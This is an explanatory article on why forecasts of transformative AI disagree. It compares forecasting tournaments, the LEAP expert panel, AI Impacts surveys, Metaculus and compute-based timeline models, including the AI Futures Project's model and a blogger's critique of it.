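# Why quantitative forecasts and narrative scenarios disagree about transformative AI

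## What kinds of forecast are being compared?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Computer scientists, economists and professional forecasters have tried for decades to estimate when it will arrive and what will happen afterwards. They use several methods, and their estimated dates differ widely.

Two forecasts from 2026 show how widely predictions differ. In April and May, a standing panel of AI experts gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's entire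 human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for a written scenario of how AI might develop.

Part of this gap exists because the forecasts have different targets, and an AI that excels at AI research may not be able to do everyone else's job. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, so a difference of decades remains.

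### How people make these forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers later score those probabilities against what happened. Participants rely mostly on reading, argument and judgement to give a probability or a date for each question, and their answers are pooled. People with top records in earlier tournaments are called superforecasters, and most of them are not AI specialists. Online platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect forecasts all year round and reward accuracy through scores or market prices. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe a difficulty with using these platforms to forecast AGI. The organisers need a question with a checkable answer, so they choose a narrower definition of AGI than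 most people have in mind. The narrower definition is easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

An expert panel is a fixed group that answers questions repeatedly. The 2050 figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who submit forecasts every month. The project runs for three years and also puts questions to superforecasters and members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Because the group is fixed, the organisers can repeat a question and compare each person's answers to check whether a change in the average came from people changing their minds or from different people replying.

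Surveys of researchers reach many more people, but usually question them only once and briefly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. For questions about timing, half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The other half received three years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The survey team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and took the mean of all the curves, so the published forecast may not match any single respondent's view. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may not be skilled forecasters.

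Compute-based models replace most of the polling with calculation. They start from measured trends in how much computing power companies use to train AI systems, how much more performance better algorithms get from the same hardware, and how well the systems do on tests. Computing power multiplied by the algorithmic gains gives effective compute. Forecasters estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires and calculate when the trend will reach that amount. Early versions based the estimate on the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons for software work. The *AI Futures Model* also includes the speed-up that AI gives to AI research.

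Nobody knows the right value for many of the quantities in such a model. The team therefore runs it many times, each with a different set of plausible values, and records when each milestone occurs. The spread of those dates is the model's forecast. Some of the values come from data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. Its members then use their judgement to adjust the result before they state their own views.

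A narrative scenario is a written, dated sequence of events that describes one possible course of AI development. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. The project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research while governments, spies and job markets react. A scenario can show how one event leads to another, which a date alone cannot, but it also commits its writers to many details at once.

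Narrative scenarios use numbers too, so "quantitative" and "narrative" forecasts overlap more than their labels suggest. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and its published background research includes original numerical forecasts.

### What a date in a forecast means

A careful forecaster usually has a probability distribution over the years in which transformative AI might arrive, perhaps with some probability left for "never". Suppose she gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over everything later. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, even though she sees an 80% chance that transformative AI won't arrive that year. Her median, the date with half the probability on each side, is the end of 2030.

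Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because the technology could be delayed for decades but can't arrive before the present, so the mode comes before the median. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario, 2027 was its authors' modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers later compared that mode with newer, median-based figures and reported a delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) sets out to correct this mistake. The group had moved its dates later by then, but by less than the comparison implies.

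A wide spread in a group's pooled forecast can mean that everyone is unsure, or that confident people disagree. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing both individual uncertainty and disagreement, and never reducing a survey to the one year at which the chance reaches 50%. In its example, the middle half of experts' probabilities for automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%, a range that a single median year doesn't show.

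Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they give the probability of one thing if another happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win an election with the conditional question of how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

Well-known AI dates tend to have conditions attached, and readers tend to drop them. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Grace and colleagues, in their main question about human-level machines, told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The LEAP date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%. Taken together, then, the panel's answers imply something like a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the year at which the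 odds become even falls later. (The sum is approximate, because medians across a group do not multiply exactly.)

### The milestones, from less to more demanding

Forecasters have grown wary of the term AGI and often use more precise milestones instead. The table lists the main ones in rough order of difficulty.

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | Work covered | Definition from |
|---|---|---|---|
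| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Coding at an AI company | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | All AI research | Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Office and other cognitive work | Forecasting Research Institute |
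| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | All cognitive work | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All tasks | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation could be fully automated | All occupations | Grace and colleagues |

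The step from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher depends on what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI without it could write flawless code but choose experiments that aren't worth running.

Whether AGI is harder to achieve than a Superhuman AI Researcher is debatable. AGI demands far more breadth, but the researcher has to match the very best people in one field, while LEAP's threshold for AGI is only the 90th percentile. The ranking also depends on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues use the looser standard of doing most economically valuable work, and they list rival definitions that require matching the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, or pursuing goals without human direction. LEAP panelists also estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists,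 which is slightly different from estimating when it will exist.

HLMI and full automation of labor, at the bottom of the table, should be nearly the same thing. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to fill every occupation. Grace and colleagues make this point and were surprised that their respondents gave such different dates for the two. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

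The table has no row for transformative AI because the term is defined by its effects. We would have to look at the economy or society to tell whether a system is transformative, because a laboratory test could not establish it. Forecasters often express transformative AI as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from abilities to effects into three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Transformation begins when the capability measurably changes productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states.

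The length of these stages is disputed. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume AI will face the same delays as earlier technologies.

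Forecasts that seem to conflict may therefore concern different stages. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are capability milestones, and a company could reach either without the public knowing. LEAP's definition of AGI requires it to be on sale at a tolerable price, which is a step closer to deployment. Other LEAP questions are about deployment itself, such as what share of American working hours AI will assist. A scenario such as *AI 2027* covers every stage in turn, so it has to specify how much time separates them.

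### When it arrives and what happens then

People disagree about both the timing of transformative AI and its outcome, meaning how fast economies grow, what happens to jobs, and whether there is a catastrophe. People who agree on one may not agree on the other. Some of the people Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics expect very capable AI soon but think the economy won't change much until the 2040s or later. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which share roughly the same premises but have very different outcomes.

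LEAP's panelists forecast the arrival of AGI and the size of AI's effect in separate questions. For the second, they estimate where AI will stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking of technologies by impact devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. A panelist could therefore expect AGI in 2035 and still rate AI's effect in 2040 as equal to electricity's.

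How quickly AI improves once it can do AI research affects both the dates of later milestones and how long anyone would have to react. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, sometimes takes months. In other runs, progress fizzles until more computing power is available.

The forecasts may differ so much because they use different methods. A survey question, a simulation and a story call for different kinds of thinking, and small choices about wording or averaging can move a date by years. If method is the main cause, the gap should shrink when people answer the same question in the same form. But the participants may matter more. Academics, superforecasters and scenario writers come to the subject by different routes, and some chose it because they already expected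 rapid change. If the participants matter more, different groups should give different answers even to identical questions.

Forecasters may also hold different beliefs about mechanisms, such as whether today's methods can reach AGI at all, whether AI will speed up AI research, and how fast firms can absorb a new technology. This kind of disagreement would remain if the questions were reworded, and it would also appear among people of similar background. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. More than one of these explanations can be true, and each may explain a different share of the disagreement about dates than of the disagreement about outcomes.

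## What do forecasting tournaments, expert panels and surveys predict?

When researchers ask people about roughly human-level AI, the middle dates range from 2030 to 2060. The table lists the main results in the order people answered. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, wrote up its AI forecasts. The figures for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo people at every task, come from surveys that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report. The latest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and Metaculus.

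| Who answered | When | Milestone | 50% date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | Grace and colleagues |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | One system that passes four tests | 2060 | Hadshar |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | One system that passes four tests | 2046 | Hadshar |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
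| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | "General AI" that passes several tests | November 2030 | Metaculus |

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 and covered threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of its 169 participants were experts and half were superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

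Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results reflect informed opinion before most of the public had used a capable chatbot.

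The main timing question asked when a single, publicly known system would meet four criteria. It would have to do the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the questioners try to catch it out
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, taken from a benchmark called APPS
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

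The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, and only nine of the experts specialised in the subject. The two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and Hadshar reports that they disagreed most about AI.

Another question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists, which left the definition to him. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Experts gave 3%, 46% and 85%.

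The answers changed a great deal when the question was about AI's effects. Over the following months, the organisers sent participants a survey with no reward for accuracy and no discussion. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and experts gave 25%. Yet in the tournament, the superforecasters had given even odds that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. They evidently thought such a system could exist for a long time without being able to replace human workers.

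They were even more doubtful about explosive economic growth. Participants estimated the probability that, in any year before 2100, world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. The median was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts. A typical superforecaster therefore thought that Bostrom would probably announce AGI by the end of the century, but that the world economy would almost certainly not grow explosively.

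Some of the follow-up answers contradict each other. The survey defined "transformative AI" as growth above that same 15% threshold and asked for its probability by 2070. It also asked for the probability of such growth by 2100, without using the label. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high, because it covers 30 more years. But experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100, and the specialists among them gave 15% and 5%. Perhaps the phrase "transformative AI" made people think of a particular story that the growth figure alone did not bring to mind. Small probabilities from this kind of exercise are rough indications at best, and a difference of five or ten percentage points may come from the wording.

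The teams also wrote down their reasons. Forecasters who gave early dates pointed to GPT-3 and other new models, and to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. Those who gave late dates replied that deep learning might have limits that more computing power could not remove. One team said its members disagreed because they used different evidence. Those with early dates projected from the last year or two, while the others looked back over some 75 years of AI research and its many failed predictions.

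Several teams also cited other forecasts, including the Metaculus dates, an AI Impacts survey and a compute-based model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The forecasts in the table are therefore not fully independent. If a platform's date changes, some participants in other exercises will change their forecasts too.

Cotra's model estimates when companies will be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI. Hadshar kept Cotra's figures for the computing power required but replaced some of her other inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, almost the same as the superforecasters' answer to the question about Bostrom and AGI by 2050. A compute-based model therefore does not have to give earlier dates than human judgement, because its results depend heavily on whose estimates it uses.

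### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025, with many more experts than the tournament had. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. Each monthly round, called a wave, has its own theme. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was about AGI and AI's long-term effects.

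Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then estimated the year, assuming this happens. LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding because one system must beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that surpassed lawyers, programmers and radiologists but made a poor primary school teacher might not qualify, depending on whether teaching counts as mainly non-physical.

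The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but in Wave 8 of LEAP their date for AGI was three years earlier. The questions differed, and so did the experts, since LEAP's include many economists and policy specialists, so the comparison cannot show how far any individual moved. The results do count against the common assumption that superforecasters are always more cautious than experts.

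Superforecasters also gave earlier dates on a much narrower question about METR's time horizons for software work. Panelists estimated when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

They also forecast the longest such time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This doubled the record in under three weeks and nearly matched the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

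Together, the experts' answers put about 20 years between an AI that can handle a full day's software task and an AI that meets LEAP's definition of AGI. That gap matters a great deal in the dispute with the scenario writers, because someone could accept the panel's software forecast and still reject its AGI date by expecting the step from coding to everything else to take three years.

#### How large an effect by 2040?

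Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave about where AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, comparable to electricity, 24% to Level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to Level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave similar chances (34%, 23% and 8.5%), and the public expected AI to have less impact.

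Levels 9 and 10 correspond roughly to transformative AI, so the experts in effect gave it a 35% chance by 2040. This seems inconsistent with their AGI forecast, which implies about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the difference may arise because the Richter figures are averages, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. Panelists may also believe that AI could remake society well before it can beat strong professionals in every office job. If so, it is a mistake to quote 2050 as the year when the panel expects AI to become important.

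When the question was repeated after nine months, average forecasts had risen. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level even though the averages rose.

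The share of experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% by spring 2026. The most popular answer among superforecasters moved from Level 7, the level of credit cards, to Level 8.

Most panelists who expect AI to have large effects also expect those effects to be good. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. Experts were especially hopeful about problem-solving, with 73% expecting AI to make people better at it. But around two-thirds of both experts and the public, and about half of superforecasters, expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

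#### Later waves

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and other dangers. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and dealt with possible benefits.

Wave 10 separates the effects of AI from the date of its arrival, because panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In LEAP's original description of rapid progress, AI outcompetes any human software engineer by 2030, independently develops new cures for cancer and finishes years of research in days or weeks.

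Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050. That is more than double their average growth of about 2% over the past two decades, and would make people far richer if it lasted many years. But it is a third of the 15% rate that the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey used to define transformative AI. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by 10% or more.

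Emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, would grow by close to 6% in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Some panelists feared that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers leave low-productivity jobs for better ones, and that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

Experts expected larger differences in health:

| Measure | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
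|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

Many panelists doubted that new treatments alone would save so many lives in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems are the main reasons these diseases still kill. Some thought that AI could help by reducing poverty. Hardly anyone expected AI to make people much happier. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were only 5.5 or 5.6, whatever happens with AI.

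These answers show that the panel's forecasts are moderate only partly because it expects AGI to arrive late. Even when asked to suppose that AI advances very fast, the median expert described a world much like the present one, but richer and healthier. The panel therefore disagrees with scenario writers about what AGI would do once it arrived, as well as about when it will arrive.

### The AI Impacts surveys

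AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, selecting them by what they had published. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could find contact details for who had published in six leading venues, about 20,000 people. The venues were the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 15% of those contacted took part. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML.

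AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the project tries to get a fair sample. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI's dangers would not be much more likely than others to open it. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders. Before the survey began, it asked test respondents to talk through the questions, which showed where they misread the wording.

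The survey takes about 15 minutes to answer. To fit more questions into that time, the survey team gives most of them to a random 5–50% of respondents. Of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey, 1,714 supplied the HLMI forecasts. The published dates are mostly quick impressions, whereas tournament forecasts followed four months of argument. But the survey reaches more people, including those who build AI systems. Sarma and colleagues regard such direct knowledge of technical progress as the main strength of expert surveys.

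The 2023 respondents, a broad sample of AI researchers, gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task (HLMI) by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date attracted most of the attention, but the 2027 figure shows that respondents thought the early dates in the scenarios were unlikely, not impossible.

The 50% date barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then came forward by 13 years in the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which was released between the last two surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records that the questions were almost the same as in earlier surveys, so new wording does not explain the shift. However, the respondents were different, because the survey does not use a fixed panel like LEAP and the team had recruited from four more venues. Some of the 13 years may therefore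 reflect who answered rather than what anyone learned.

A more serious reason to treat the 2047 date for HLMI with caution is that the 2023 survey put full automation of labor, which ought to arrive at about the same time, at 2116. A reader who saw only one of these dates would get a misleading idea of what AI researchers expect.

Survey questions about AI's effects mainly cover whether they will be good or bad, rather than how large they will be. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, though many of them still saw some chance of disaster.

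AI Impacts ran its next survey in 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the predicted dates moved earlier again. The delay is a weakness in such a fast-changing field, because the respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. LEAP's panelists, who answer every month, can react to a new model within weeks.

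### Metaculus

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the platform's dates respond fastest to news. Its best-known AGI question asks when the first "general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a single system must pass a Turing test, show robotic abilities and score highly on two benchmarks to qualify. These are APPS, which the 2022 tournament also used, and MMLU, which tests knowledge across academic and professional subjects.

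In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The middle half of the probability fell between March 2028 and October 2036. A question with a lower bar, for "weakly general" AI, had a median of September 2027.

These definitions make it difficult to compare Metaculus with LEAP. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be unable to carry out long tasks on its own well enough to replace a worker, a possibility the Longterm Wiki also raises. LEAP's target is much closer to replacing workers in nearly all office jobs. The Metaculus target is harder in one respect, because it requires a robot, while LEAP leaves out physical work. Some of the 20-year gap between November 2030 and 2050 must still come from the difference in targets.

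A comparison from 2022 avoids part of this problem. Hadshar notes that on 31 October, the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. For a similar list of tests, the tournament's experts gave 2046 and its superforecasters gave 2060. The tournament's list included an Atari game where the Metaculus list has robotics, and robotics was probably the harder requirement. The Metaculus users therefore gave the earliest date for what looks like the harder target. An easier definition can't explain that, so the explanation must lie in who was forecasting or how they did it.

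Since then the Metaculus date has moved in both directions:

| When | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 |

The early 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which has been open since August 2020, and the February 2026 figure comes from a copy of the same page on the Longterm Wiki. The median date moved back by three years between those two figures, then recovered most of that change in the roughly five months to July. Over the whole period, though, the median became about nine years earlier in less than four years.

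Metaculus users have also forecast what follows AGI, but in much smaller numbers. The median forecast from 357 people was 28 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. Adding that to September 2027, the platform's date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in early 2030, some months before the platform's date for general AI. The sum is approximate, because medians do not add up exactly and different people answered each question, but the three forecasts are still inconsistent. Metaculus has no step that reconciles them.

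Only a few dozen people have answered the questions about the economy. For the fifth year after AGI, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% for world economic growth, with the middle half of the probability between 3.4% and 11.6%. Another 28 expected about 40% of the American population to be in work, compared with roughly 60% today. That would be a far greater upheaval than LEAP's median expert describes, and it would come within five years of AGI. Even so, the median growth forecast on this platform, which has the earliest dates, is only about half the 15% threshold in some definitions of transformative AI.

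## What do compute-based models predict?

Compute-based models tend to give earlier dates than surveys and panels. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed these models in early 2026, the models' central estimates for AGI fell in the 2030s, and some have since moved earlier. People still choose many of the inputs, but anyone can change an input and see how the date changes, and so find out which inputs make a forecast early or late.

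### From a trend to a date

The predicted date of a milestone depends on how much effective compute it requires and how fast effective compute grows. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses current growth rates of 2.6 times a year for computing power and 5 times a year for software efficiency. Effective compute therefore grows 13 times a year, or tenfold about every 11 months. At that rate, a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is 2.7 years away, and one that needs a million times as much is 5.4 years away.

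While growth continues at this pace, a modeller can therefore be wrong about the requirement by a factor of a thousand and miss the date by less than three years. But chips, electricity and investment are all limited, and once growth slows, the same mistake could make the forecast wrong by decades. Modellers have mostly argued about how to set the requirement.

### Comparing AI with the brain

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made early forecasts by estimating how many operations the human brain performs per second and working out when computers would match it. The AI Futures Project recounts that Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds that it will arrive by 2028.

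Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to *train* an AI comparable to a brain, since even a computer as fast as a brain still has to learn. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison chosen, which could be the computation one brain performs while growing up or as much as the computation in the whole evolution of nervous systems. Cotra spread her probabilities over several such anchors, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

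Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model also based its compute requirement on the brain, but it let AI contribute to AI research before reaching that level. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, total research effort grows and software improves faster, although each improvement takes more effort than the last.

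With Davidson's own inputs, the model gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Updating the growth rates moved the forecast by about a decade without any change to Davidson's account of how AI develops. GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

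### Extrapolating time horizons

The AI Futures Project argues that tests of AI systems now provide better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It starts from METR's time horizons for software work and asks how long a task an AI would have to handle before a company could hand all its coding over to AI. An AI that can handle tasks of that length meets the project's requirement for an Automated Coder.

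A simplified version of the calculation starts from the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 3.1 hours in spring 2026. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. That requires 9.3 doublings, which at four months each would take 37 months, until about June 2029. If it instead needs 6,000 hours, or three working years, and each doubling takes 5.5 months, the 10.9 doublings would take 60 months, until about May 2031.

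Both pairs of inputs are Daniel Kokotajlo's. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he used a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required horizon of three years in the original model, then changed them to four months and one year by April. Most of the difference of nearly two years comes from the doubling time, because tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each.

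The full model includes acceleration, which neither calculation does. It links time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so horizons grow more slowly if chip production slows and faster if AI speeds up AI research.

The modellers also argue that doublings of the time horizon will get easier, so growth must at some point become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They reason that an AI that beats humans at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite.

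This assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The 9.3 doublings in the example then take 25 months instead of 37. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months, so the AI would reach any horizon, however long, within that time.

### titotal's critique and the rebuilt model

*AI 2027* came with an earlier version of this calculation. In 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of it. One of the main objections was to the shape of the curve. METR's trend then had only 11 data points, and titotal drew several very different curves that all fitted them, including a steady exponential and a curve that shoots up to infinity within a few years. The data could not settle which was right, so the forecast depended heavily on the modellers' theoretical reasons for expecting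 superexponential growth.

titotal also objected to how the model responded to its inputs. A superexponential curve can make the starting point almost irrelevant. In the example above, suppose that today's best AI could manage only 11-second tasks instead of three-hour ones. It would need ten more doublings, which would take another 40 months at a steady pace. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they add only about ten months. A model that gives nearly the same date for an AI a thousand times less capable, by its own measure, is not learning much from that measure.

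Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available. He defended using intuition to adjust the inputs, and he thought the model was worth publishing because readers could then see the reasoning behind the dates in *AI 2027*. That is a good reason to publish a model, but it gives someone who rejects the superexponential assumption no reason to accept the dates. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to be tested independently, as climate models are, and a pseudonymous blogger did much of the testing of this one.

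In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model. The old version, with median inputs, had predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. It gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new version gave December 2031. The modellers break down the five-year difference from the earlier of the two dates as follows:

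| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly those for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor | 1 year |

The largest change corrected the old model's assumption that doubling the research effort would permanently double the rate of progress, as if new improvements never became harder to find. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the intermediate years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these and other modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

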